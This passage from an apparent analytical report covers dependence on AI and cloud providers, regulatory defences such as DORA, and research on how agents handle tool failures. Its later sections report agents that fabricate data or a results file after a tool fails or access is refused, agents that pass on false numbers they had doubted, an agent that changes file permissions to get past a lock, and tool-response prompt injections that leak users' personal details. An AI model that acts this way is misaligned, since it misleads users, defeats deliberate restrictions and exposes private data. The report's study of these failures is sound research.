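For example, suppose the provider wants the parcel company's delivery data. If sharing the data costs the company $1 million and the data are worth $3 million to the provider, a discount of $2 million leaves both better off. If sharing costs the company $5 million, the provider would not be willing to give a discount large enough to cover it, and does better to drop the demand and charge more. This holds whichever side is more dependent. Wagner concludes that a large state that already sets its tariffs to extract the greatest economic gain has no political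 influence left to gain from that trade.

Wagner's model has two parties who know each other's interests, and Wagner accepts that real disputes are messier. Wagner's objection also seems weaker when a government gives the order than when a company does. The government doesn't collect the provider's fees, so it can't simply raise the price and may only be able to get a political concession.

Threats also drive users to diversify, so this kind of leverage shrinks as it is used. Farrell and Newman report that China's government began to rethink its reliance on foreign chips when the United States moved to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from global supply chains. In the example, a single serious threat might persuade the parcel company to prepare a two-day switch, which would permanently cut its exposure from $60 million to $4 million. But a country may need many years to build its own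 chip industry, and until then the threat still works. Farrell and Newman think the United States would lose most if its European allies moved away, because those allies already control some hubs and could build others.

Critics also point out that controllers depend on their customers. This protects large customers best. Anthropic, for example, can't easily break with Amazon or Google, because so many of its sales go through them. A provider with a million customers would be barely affected by losing one small courier.

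Cut-offs often fail to change the target's policy. Keohane and Nye observe that the weaker side may care more about the dispute, be more united and be more willing to suffer. Economic pressure can also provoke a much worse response, as when Japan answered the American embargo of 1940–41 by attacking Pearl Harbor. Robert Pape, in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), re-examined 40 cases that earlier researchers had counted as successes and accepted only five. Hirschman looked back critically on the 1945 book in *Beyond asymmetry*, and Wagner reports that Hirschman no longer thought the influence effect as significant as the book had implied.

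Counts like Pape's probably understate the power of threats. If a user gives in at the first hint, no cut-off takes place, so the cases researchers can count are mostly those in which the user had already decided to hold out. A cut-off can also succeed without winning any concession if the government's aim is to deny a rival some capability.

These objections limit what a controller can obtain, but they don't help a parcel company that has already lost its provider and needs 30 days to find another. Users therefore also try to reduce their exposure in advance.

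### Three defences a user can choose

The most complete defence against a model provider is to run an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download. This blocks both of Farrell and Newman's mechanisms, because the prompts stay on the user's own machines and nobody can remotely withdraw a copy that the user already has.

But the user still needs chips, electricity and people who can run the system. If the parcel company rents a cloud server for its model, it has replaced one controller with another. The copy also becomes outdated, and the developer may keep later versions closed. If the developer trained hidden behaviour into the model, the user may not find it by inspecting the parameters. An open model may also perform worse than the best commercial one. For the parcel company, an open model may make more sense as a tested backup for the most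 urgent work, so that deliveries continue while the company looks for a new provider.

Using several suppliers makes switching faster and keeps access to the strongest commercial models. It also helps in ordinary price negotiations, because the supplier knows the customer can leave. The payments company Form3 runs its services on several clouds at once, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). Running on all of them at once avoids the hidden bugs of a rarely used backup.

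Each added supplier must be integrated and tested, and the customer may lose bulk discounts. Each one also sees some of the customer's data, so using several suppliers can reduce the chokepoint effect while making the panopticon effect worse. It offers little protection if the suppliers answer to the same government or share a data centre, where a single fault could disable them all (common-cause failure).

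A contract with a notice period attacks the problem from the other side, by giving the user time to switch while the service still runs. The days lost are then the switching time minus the notice:

days lost = max(0, days needed to switch − days of notice)

If the parcel company gets 20 days' notice, its 30-day switch leaves it without service for ten days, and its exposure falls from $60 million to $20 million. With 30 days' notice, it pays only for the switch. Negotiating a notice period is the cheapest defence, at least for a customer large enough to get one.

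Small customers usually have to accept standard terms, which often let the provider suspend an account immediately for security or legal reasons. A government order can also override the notice period. Compensation may be small too. If the contract caps damages at one year's fees, the parcel company can recover at most $6 million of its $60 million. A notice period also doesn't protect customers if the service stays up but slowly gets worse, unless the contract sets measurable standards for speed and quality.

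### What the law requires

A law can give smaller customers protections they couldn't negotiate, and a regulator can see when many firms rely on the same supplier. The most developed rules cover finance.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to protect themselves in their contracts with technology suppliers. They must keep a register of these suppliers and write termination rights and minimum notice periods into the contracts. For services that support critical functions, they also need an exit plan, and the contract must oblige the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

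DORA also lets EU authorities directly oversee suppliers that they designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 suppliers, including the largest American cloud companies. The first annual report on incidents under DORA shows the need for this oversight, since it attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

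*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A subsidiary in Dublin or Luxembourg can answer a regulator's questions, but it may not be able to keep a service running if its American parent has to switch it off. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using a supplier, but that would also cut the banks off from the service.

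Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a December 2 meeting in Paris indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct EU financial supervision.

The United Kingdom has a similar regime for *critical third parties*, suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury decides which companies the regime covers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* links the regime to an October 2025 outage at one cloud provider that affected numerous financial firms.

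The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but they bind a company only once the Treasury has designated it. The first four designations, of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, took effect on July 13, 2026. Wraight reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on November 17. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, although the large cloud providers also sell access to AI models.

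The UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says that regulators can gather information from major technology providers, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. The Bank of England's *PS16/24* lists eight areas that the rules cover, including managing supply chains and terminating services. Celent's *Operational Resilience* explains that a designated company must map its services and their interdependencies within 12 months. The company must also have measures for ending a service in an orderly and timely way. Regulators could use the mapping to see whether two suppliers share a hidden dependency.

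Neither regime helps the courier, because it isn't a financial firm. The British rules cover only systemic services to the financial sector, and financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* states that designation is not authorisation, so a bank shouldn't treat it as an endorsement. The rules can make a withdrawal more orderly, but they can't stop a foreign government from ordering one.

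European proposals for digital sovereignty try to address that risk by bringing the hubs under European authority. In October 2025 the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which scores cloud services on criteria such as whose law applies to them and who controls their supply chain. It is a purchasing tool for public bodies and places no duties on private customers. The Commission's 2026 work programme also included a Cloud and AI Development Act, which will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

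In Farrell and Newman's terms, sovereignty is the only one of these responses that changes which state has authority over the hub. The US government would find it much harder to command a European company that ran its own data centres under European law. But the company would probably still buy American-designed chips, and a protected supplier with few competitors could raise its prices. The leverage would also pass to European governments, which could use it against their own citizens and companies. A user who fears any controller, including its own government, gains more from being able to leave a service quickly than from changing which state has authority over it.

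## Experiments in which tools report their failures: do agents recover?

A second map company helps the courier only if the agent turns to it when the first one fails. Researchers test this by breaking a tool on purpose, a method called *fault injection*. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many real failures are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for, whereas researchers can repeat an injected fault as often as they like.

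### Breaking a tool on purpose

Researchers add a layer of code between the agent's harness and its tools. The layer lets most calls through, but at chosen moments it returns an error, such as a timeout or a message that the tool no longer exists. The researchers also run the same task without these errors, changing nothing else, so they can attribute a difference in the results to the errors.

Some companies also deliberately break their own live services, a practice called *chaos engineering*. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, traces it to Netflix. Netflix's ChaosMonkey program shuts down servers at random to test whether the system starts new ones automatically, according to *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018).

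Agents are harder to test than servers because the same agent can act differently each time it does the same task. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks in simulated systems for jobs such as managing files and booking travel. Even without a fault, two runs of the same model on the same task left the system in the same final state only 63.3% of the time. A fault has a measurable effect only if it lowers agreement clearly below that level.

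### What reported failures cost

Random faults can also make a bad strategy look good. If a fault disappears on the next call, an agent that retries blindly succeeds, and one that sensibly switches to another tool gets no credit for switching. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes in advance how each task can still succeed. In one scenario, retrying works. In another, a tool stays blocked for the whole task, and the agent has to get the same data through a different tool. In the last, every useful tool stays blocked, so the agent should stop and hand the task to a person.

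Each call to an unblocked tool also has a 40% chance of failing at random. Six of the nine types of random failure are signalled: timeouts, rate limits, server errors, login errors, garbled responses and changed formats. In the other three, the tool returns incomplete, outdated or wrong data with no error, so the overall results mix both kinds of failure.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, most of them customer service for a shop, an airline or a telecoms company. Success rates were lower with faults than without in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set. The largest drop was from 71.9% to 25.2%, for the small model Qwen3-4B on one set of shop tasks. The exception was a six-point rise on a set of only 50 airline tasks, which Chen and colleagues attribute to chance. Some of the smallest drops may also be due to chance.

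These losses depend heavily on the failure rate. If 40% of calls fail independently, an agent that makes five calls has a 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% chance of meeting no fault. At a 5% failure rate, the chance is 77%. When Chen and colleagues lowered the rate from 40% to 5%, Qwen3-4B's success on shop tasks rose from 21.6% to 53.2%, against about 64% with no faults. They chose 40% as a severe test, and a service that works 99% of the time would reduce the agent's success far less on an average day. But real failures come in clusters, and almost every call may fail at once, so neither the average day nor the severe test shows how the agent would perform during an outage.

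A single fault may do little damage. Across 1,920 runs, Kraishan injected at most one fault in each. Timeouts and renamed parameters had no clear effect on the final state, but a missing tool did, cutting agreement with a clean run to 39.9%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs after an explicit error, and in 58.8% when a tool returned a plausible but wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs with no injected fault, partly because the simulated systems produce errors of their own.

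Longer tasks give tools more chances to fail. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) has agents fill gaps in timetables and other plans. To test the effect of failures, Yang and colleagues rejected 10% or 30% of an agent's calls at random, using only one model, Qwen3.5-122B, and one kind of plan, a course timetable. Performance fell noticeably at 10% and further at 30%, and it fell most on plans with many gaps. The model averages about 156 steps per task, so if each step is one call, a 10% rate means around 15 rejections.

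Calls to the language model can fail too. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, describe AgentChaos, a test that injects faults into the connection between an agent and its model's API. The share of tasks that agents solved on the first attempt fell by up to 50 percentage points, though typical losses may be much smaller.

### Finding another way

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could find another way to answer a question after permanently losing a tool. They turned a public collection of database queries into 4,450 functions and set 830 questions, each of which an agent could answer in at least two ways. When the agent called its first suitable function, the test environment disabled that function, reported that it was unavailable and suggested trying another.

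Accuracy dropped sharply even though the tools clearly reported their failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 71.4% to 41.1%, and GPT-4o from 60.5% to 38.4%. Three open-weight models with 70 to 72 billion parameters lost between 19 and 29 percentage points.

Agents mainly had difficulty finding the alternative. In 53% to 66% of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues skipped the search and gave the model Qwen 2.5 a list of three functions, losing one hardly affected its performance. During an outage, the courier's agent should therefore do better with a short list of approved map services than with a large catalogue to search.

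Agents also misjudge what has gone wrong. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks with five kinds of fault. The documentation may be out of date, the agent's request may be altered before it reaches the tool, the tool may crash or time out, the answer may arrive in an unexpected format, or two sources may disagree. Some of these faults produce no error message. People confirmed that every task remained solvable, but the best of 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved only 51.3%. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 41.0%.

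After the first failed call, models most often called the same tool again. They did so in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, while fewer than 12% of runs ended at that point. Models that retried a lot did not do clearly better or worse. Retrying can't fix a request that uses an outdated field name, for example.

On a sample of 200 tasks, Tian and colleagues gave five models a second chance after a failure. Ten extra rounds of work raised the success rate by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points. A brief description of the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points, so the agents had mostly needed a diagnosis rather than more time. The researchers could describe the faults because they had planted them. In daily use, an agent would have to get the same information from the service's error message or work it out.

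### Do better models cope better?

The models in these experiments are weaker than the current best. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and by December 2026 even GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were no longer among the strongest models. Newer models probably complete more of these tasks, but it is less clear that tool failures make them fail a smaller share of the tasks they would otherwise complete.

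Wang and colleagues compared different sizes of the same models. Larger versions generally answered more questions, but they still lost much of their accuracy when a function was disabled. Chen and colleagues' results varied by task. On one set of shop tasks, Qwen3-235B kept 73% of its fault-free success rate, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B kept 28%. On a general test of tool use, the large model solved far more tasks, but both models kept about 43% of their fault-free success rates.

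Extra reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Kraishan tested three models that reason at length before they answer, along with a version of each that doesn't. After a fault, the reasoning models changed their plan 10.4 percentage points more often but noticed the problem 9.3 points less often. Both groups recovered at about the same rate. In ToolBench-X, by contrast, the reasoning version of one Qwen model solved 41.9% of tasks and the ordinary version solved 37.2%.

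### Helping agents recover

Chen and colleagues tried to improve recovery in two ways. One is a memory, a block of text that they add to the agent's instructions. It lists which tools can replace which, and gives rules on when to retry, check a result or ask a person. For each combination of tool and error, it also estimates how often a task with that error still succeeds. With no earlier data, the estimate is:

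estimated success rate = (1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

If six of eight tasks recovered from a timeout in the product search, the estimate is 7/10. This is the estimated share of tasks that end well after the error, which may differ from the chance that the next retry will work.

The other method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises on many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Here the model got the full reward for completing a task, minus deductions for long or repetitive attempts, and a smaller reward for getting part of the way. It had the memory available while it practised. Chen and colleagues then tested Qwen3-4B on 402 shop tasks that it had not practised:

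| Help for the agent | Success without faults | Success with faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Memory | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Both | 63.9% | 40.8% |

The memory alone closed more than a third of the gap, and it needs no training. Most of its benefit came from the list of substitutes and the rules. In a test on all 1,339 shop tasks, these raised success from 23.2% to 33.7%, while the estimated success rates alone raised it only to 24.9%. A developer could write such a list by hand. The results in the table depend on updating the memory after each task, using the benchmark's assessment of whether the agent succeeded. The courier's agent would rarely find out so quickly and reliably whether it had succeeded.

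*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) relied more on training. The researchers injected failures into records of agents at work, had GPT-5 rewrite each record to include a sensible recovery, and trained models on more than 50,000 of these rewritten records. When an error occurred while a trained model was working, the system also looked up the most similar of about 55 example failures and gave the model the matching remedy. The share of failures from which Gemma 3 12B recovered rose from 23.75% to 89.68%. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 21.83% to 79.77%, and two other models also improved greatly.

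The lookup accounts for much of this. Without it, Gemma recovered from 61.4% of failures and Llama from 48.6%. The test also favours the method, because GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the results. The models may have partly learned to recover in ways that GPT-5 grades highly. Vuddanti and colleagues also report success on errors absent from the training examples, but the recovery rates they give for that test are the same as in the main one, so they add little independent support.

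Woo and colleagues studied whether the way an error reaches a model affects its response, apart from the error's content. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Error text normally appears inside the tool's response. When a temporary error appeared there, five of the six models in the first study retried the call in at most 37% of cases, although retrying was correct. When the researchers moved the same error into a note in the user's part of the conversation, those five models responded correctly almost every time.

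They then tried the method at 30 points in real sessions of a coding agent. They kept the failed call in the conversation and added a note to the user's turn that restated the error and gave one sentence of advice, such as to retry or to tell the user. One larger model's rate of correct next actions rose from about 23% to 58%. Because the advice named the right kind of action, the result measures how well a model follows a diagnosis. The 30 points also came from only six sessions.

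In practice, software has to diagnose the error first. Woo and colleagues built the method into the program that runs the model, with fixed rules for recognising errors. On ToolMaze, a public test of recovery from tool failures, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 points for larger ones. The rules produced the right advice for only 29.8% of the errors and none for most of the rest. A version that knew the type of every injected fault raised success by another 17 to 19 points. On Kraishan's tasks, the method had no measurable effect. Woo and colleagues suggest that correcting one step may not be enough to change the outcome of a long task.

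Like Tian and colleagues' hints, these experiments show that telling an agent what kind of failure it faces helps a lot. A map company could do this cheaply by stating in each error whether a retry can work. Moving error text into the user's turn is riskier because models give more authority to what users say. If an attacker hides an instruction in an error message, the model may mistake it for the user's request. Woo and colleagues pointed out this danger but did not test it.

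### Knowing when to stop

Almost all the success rates so far measure whether an agent finishes its task. Bench2Robust uses its scenario where nothing works only in training, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for correctly stopping. The training reward gives none either, because Chen and colleagues feared that rewarding an agent for stopping would teach it to give up too soon. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that agents learn when to stop.

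Their random login errors add to the problem because the same tool never fails at random more than twice in a row, so an agent that keeps trying after a login error will often get through and earn the reward. With memory and training combined, success on tasks with these errors rose from 13.5% to 36.1%. In real use, the same persistence could mean trying to get past a deliberate refusal. The examples in *PALADIN* teach a safer rule: if the agent lacks permission, it should end the task and report this without retrying.

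Wang and colleagues tested whether models stop when they cannot succeed by giving two models only functions that could not answer the question. Llama 3.3 often gave up before using all its turns. Qwen 2.5, a model of similar size, usually continued until it ran out of turns, so a model's overall ability is a poor predictor of whether it will stop.

How an error is presented to the model also affects whether it stops. In Woo and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after 95% of errors that it could not fix. When the researchers replaced the failed call in the conversation with a note telling the model to inform the user, it stopped in only 2% of cases. When they kept the failed call and added the same note in a new turn, it stopped every time. A developer who deletes old errors to save space could therefore unknowingly make a model less likely to stop when it should.

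Woo and colleagues also ran a coding agent on tasks that needed data from a service that refused access. Without their method, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs, and in 5 it wrote a results file with data it could only have made up. With the method, in all 12 runs it made one request, reported the refusal and wrote no file. The test shows that agents can fabricate data after a service reports a failure, but it covered only two models and six tasks, too few to estimate how often this happens.

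### When the error message is wrong

A tool may report a failure even though the action went through, as with the courier's refund that was paid twice. Mansoor and colleagues measured how much it helps to check before retrying. They ran 300 trials at three fault levels, in which a small Gemini model had either to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, or to record an invoice. At the highest level, 35% of calls timed out after the request had been sent, and other faults delayed or truncated the results.

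At that level, agents that retried without checking repeated an action in 72% of the customer runs and 76% of the invoice runs. With checks and idempotency keys, both figures fell to 20%, and success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. On the invoice task, the agents without checks still reached a correct final record in 96% of runs, so a benchmark that scored only the final record would have rated them highly despite the repeated actions.

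A separate test suggests that checking matters more than retrying. Agents that retried blindly succeeded in about 58% of runs, those that checked and never retried in 80%, and those that checked before retrying in 72%. The last two figures are too close to show which method is better. The agents in the blind group were told to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so the test measures the harm done by blind retries. It doesn't show how often agents would choose to retry blindly.

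## Experiments in which tools fail without saying so: do agents notice?

An agent will look for another map service only if it knows that the first one has failed. When a service reports success but returns bad data, the agent has to detect the failure from the data. Some bad data look broken, such as a row of symbols in place of a distance, but some look normal, such as a delivery list with half the stops missing.

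Researchers have injected both kinds of fault, and similar faults occur in real scientific tools. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) points out that the code between a tool and the agent can also lose information.

### Responses with no usable answer

Sethi and colleagues tested the simplest case, with 1,024 questions about 16 fictional company systems. Each question asks for one exact value, such as an account balance or a patient's latest blood result. The model must call its only tool, and every call returns the same useless response. The model can't find the value anywhere else or remember it from training, so the only correct answer is that the value is unavailable.

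The answers fell into four groups: honest reports, fabrications, unfaithful refusals and hedged answers. In an *unfaithful refusal*, the model gives no value and invents a reason, for example that it can't look up bank balances. In a *hedged* answer, it passes on a value with a warning, for example by repeating "#Zx!!" and adding that the balance may be corrupted.

The main measure combines the two kinds of false statement:

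dishonest rate = (fabrications + unfaithful refusals) / all trials

For 336 questions, the tool's description didn't cover the requested value, so models that declined for that reason were right. Sethi and colleagues therefore drew their main results from the other 688 questions.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a short instruction to base its answer on the tool's result, answered 14.10% of these dishonestly. Almost all the dishonest answers were fabrications. The rate depended mainly on whether the tool had reported the failure:

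| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated data | ok | 18.6% |
| Garbled value | ok | 23.3% |
| The word REDACTED in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

Each row covers 86 trials. The model gave no dishonest answers in the 172 trials with a reported error, but the true rate in such cases could still be almost 2%. The model did worst when something else appeared in place of the value.

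The overall figure of 14.10% depends on the mix of failures, since six of the eight equally common types were unsignalled. In the bug reports that Iannillo and colleagues studied, only 19.1% of failures were wrong results without an error. If unsignalled failures had made up that share here, the overall figure would fall to about 3.6%, although people probably underreport such failures.

Instructions matter too. Many developers build agents with a *framework*, ready-made software that includes its own instructions to the model. Sethi and colleagues read the instructions in nine frameworks and found no guidance on what to do when a tool returns an error or an unusable result. They tried three of the nine on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dishonest rate was 12.06% with smolagents, 13.41% with LlamaIndex and 24.67% with CrewAI, whose instructions most firmly require a final answer. The LlamaIndex and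 CrewAI figures come from a simpler test with a single recorded tool response, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

Three other models also fabricated more often when told to rely on the tool's result. Only one answer in 5,111 was hedged. A related model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned the labels, and a person checked only 30 of them, so the large gap between signalled and unsignalled failures is more certain than the exact percentages.

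### Silent ingestion

A tool can return an incomplete response that looks complete. Kaynar and colleagues gave four models tasks that required two to seven tool calls, using real files, databases and a local web server. They ran 2,100 trials with a fault and compared each final answer with the correct one.

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
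| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. A developer who compared only their success rates would miss this.

Partial data caused the most trouble for every model. Across all four, 38.3% of these runs ended in a fabrication, and even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2%. The true rate is probably higher, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault fired, it left the tool's output unchanged. The tool might have returned only one row, for instance, leaving nothing to cut.

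Kaynar and colleagues found that, in runs with a lasting fault, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of cases, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it at most once. This is evidence against the possibility, which they considered, that agents fabricate when they are running out of steps after many failed retries. When the data were partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

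They call this *silent ingestion*: the agent accepts bad data the first time it receives them, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on them. For example, an agent that receives only half of a sales table may do every later step correctly and still get the wrong total.

The retry counts alone don't prove this explanation, since agents retry more when they get an error message. A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable.

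Written reasoning seems to help agents notice tool failures. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% on partial data. The share of correct answers hardly changed. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults less often than ordinary versions, which seems to conflict with this result. But Kraishan compared separately trained models, while Kaynar and colleagues removed the reasoning from the same agents. Being able to write down a doubt may help even if training a model to reason at length does not.

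### Why the studies disagree about reported errors

Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers after timeouts or server errors in their main test. Kaynar and colleagues found fabrication in 14.7% of runs with a timeout, 15.3% of those with a locked file and 13.2% of those with a missing login.

Part of the gap comes from scoring. Kaynar and colleagues count any wrong answer stated as fact as fabricated. After a timeout, a retry had a 50% chance of working, and the agent then had to finish a task with several steps. If it got the data but miscalculated, the run counted as a fabrication. Sethi and colleagues asked for a single value, which required no calculation. Subtracting the rate of wrong answers in fault-free runs from the 14.7% would show how much of it the timeout caused.

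The tasks also differed in what the agents had to work with. Every task by Kaynar and colleagues had another route to the answer, such as a second file. An agent that looked for that route could pick up related but unsuitable data and present the result with confidence. In the bank example, the agent had only an error message, so it would have had to invent a figure.

The choice of models also mattered. When the tool reported that data were unavailable, DeepSeek never fabricated, while the small Llama model fabricated in 33% of runs. Sethi and colleagues ran their full set of tests only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is much more capable than that Llama model.

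The two results are therefore compatible. An explicit error makes fabrication less likely but doesn't prevent it in a long task where other data is available. The coding agent that made up a results file after a refusal in Woo and colleagues' tests fits this pattern.

An agent also should not take every alternative route it finds. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing the permissions on a locked file. When they lifted this block, DeepSeek's share of correct answers on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing the permissions was a harmless repair in a test environment, but if the courier's dispatcher had locked the file on purpose, it would override the dispatcher's decision.

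### Plausible but false results

A garbled balance at least gives the agent something to notice. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested results that look normal and are false. (This is a different team from the one behind AgentCE-Bench.) They gave 14 models three tools:

- A web search, for 418 factual questions. The researchers rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
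- A sub-agent, a second AI model that reads a document and reports back. The researchers replaced one main claim in its summary with a false one.
- A code executor, which runs the agent's programs, for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers changed the size of each number in its output by a factor of up to two, and in half of the problems they also reversed its sign.

The *adoption rate* is how often the agent uses the false content in its final answer when a tool has delivered it. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

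| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adopting a search result can be reasonable. People give models a search tool because the models' knowledge goes out of date, and the rewritten results no longer contained the right answer. The override rate is a fairer test, although trusting the search can still make sense for facts that change quickly. On questions whose answers never change, models gave up a correct answer 53.9% of the time. All 14 models can correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after false search results several named a monkey, Albert II.

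Agents apply a rough plausibility test. When the search results made an absurd substitution, such as giving "11" as the German chancellor, adoption of the false answer fell to 12.6%. In the arithmetic problems, agents adopted 56.3% of false numbers with the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. Agents are much less likely to catch an error that has the right format and a sensible size.

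Yang and colleagues also tried four stronger models on 90 of the search questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted between 48.9% and 59.3% of the false answers, and their override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%. Ninety questions are too few to rank the four models. Their successors may resist better, but these results don't justify assuming so without testing.

### Noticing without telling the user

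An agent may doubt a result and pass it on anyway. Yang and colleagues found a warning in only 4.2% of the search and arithmetic answers that contained false content. Most of the warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the figure is 1.5%.

In the arithmetic runs where two Qwen models gave the false number, their final reasoning mentioned some conflict or problem in 88% and 96% of cases. Some of these remarks concerned rounding or formatting, so the figures overstate how often the models recognised the fault. In 73% and 64% of cases, the reasoning contained the correct number. Helping a model notice faults is not enough if it writes down the correct number and then reports a different one.

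The setup may explain some of this. The researchers had told the models to use the code executor, which a model could take as an instruction to report whatever the executor returns. In a comparison with six models, agents adopted 40.2% of the false numbers that came from the executor, but only 1.8% of similar false numbers that the user stated in the question. When the user stated the number, the models had no tool and worked out the answer themselves.

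Yang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three models just after the tool's first result. A simple classifier could distinguish runs with false numbers from runs with correct ones almost perfectly, even though the models had accepted the number in both. This information is hard to use. A small shift in one Qwen model's internal activity lowered its adoption of false numbers from 58% to 45%, but a large shift cut its accuracy with a working tool from 100% to 10%.

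### Results that contain instructions

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, measured how often agents obey three kinds of instruction hidden in tool responses: to pass on the user's personal details, to do a different task, and to answer in a certain style.

The requests for personal details succeeded in 78% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Attempts to replace the task succeeded in 10% to 51%, and demands about style in 7% to 37%. The leaks often barely affected the task. GPT-4o leaked details in 86% of cases, but its task completion fell only from 75.5% to 73.1%, so a user who looked at the finished work would rarely have seen anything wrong.

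Larger versions of the Qwen and Llama models leaked less than smaller ones but followed the demands about style more often. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions well also follow instructions that only look like a user's. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the mechanism still matters because checking whether a distance or price is plausible would not detect an added instruction.

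### Do agents check when they can?

When a tool returns a false result, the agent can often still access the correct data. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in which the source table stays correct and only a tool's report about it is false. In one task, Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the tool attributed that figure to Store A. An agent could discover the error by reading the original rows.

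On 118 tasks, agents using GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 92% to 99% of the time when their tools returned correct results. A false result lowered this by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the framework.

Across three models and three frameworks, agents went back to check the data after only 17% to 21% of wrong totals, swapped rankings and swapped labels. They did so in 67% of runs when a tool gave them an outdated description of the data. For most types of error, the share of agents that recovered was almost the same as the share that checked. This suggests that looking at the rows was usually enough to recover, though the more careful agents may also have been better at the task.

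Tao and Yin then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a second attempt. Only the first suitable tool result was false, so later calls could return correct data.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| A fresh second attempt, without seeing the first answer | 100% |
| A second attempt that checks the first answer | 90% |
| The same, with a general checklist in both attempts | 97% |

Starting again worked at least as well as checking the first answer. This may be because an earlier answer can steer the second attempt towards the same mistake. The difference may also come from the automatic scorer, which accepted only 80% of the checking method's answers on a sample of 20 tasks, while two people accepted all of them. Starting again roughly doubled the time, from 17 to 36 seconds.

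A second attempt helps only if the agent can get better data. In a separate test, agents worked on 24 tasks from public data sets and made the second attempt twice for each task. When the data were correct the second time, agents that started again succeeded in all 48 runs, and agents that reviewed their earlier work succeeded in 47 of 48. When the data were still false, neither method succeeded in any run.

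In a larger test, the researchers allowed later tool results to be false as well. In 101 runs, an agent checked and still gave the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned false data. Querying a faulty source again can return the same error.

### Instructions that help, and their limits

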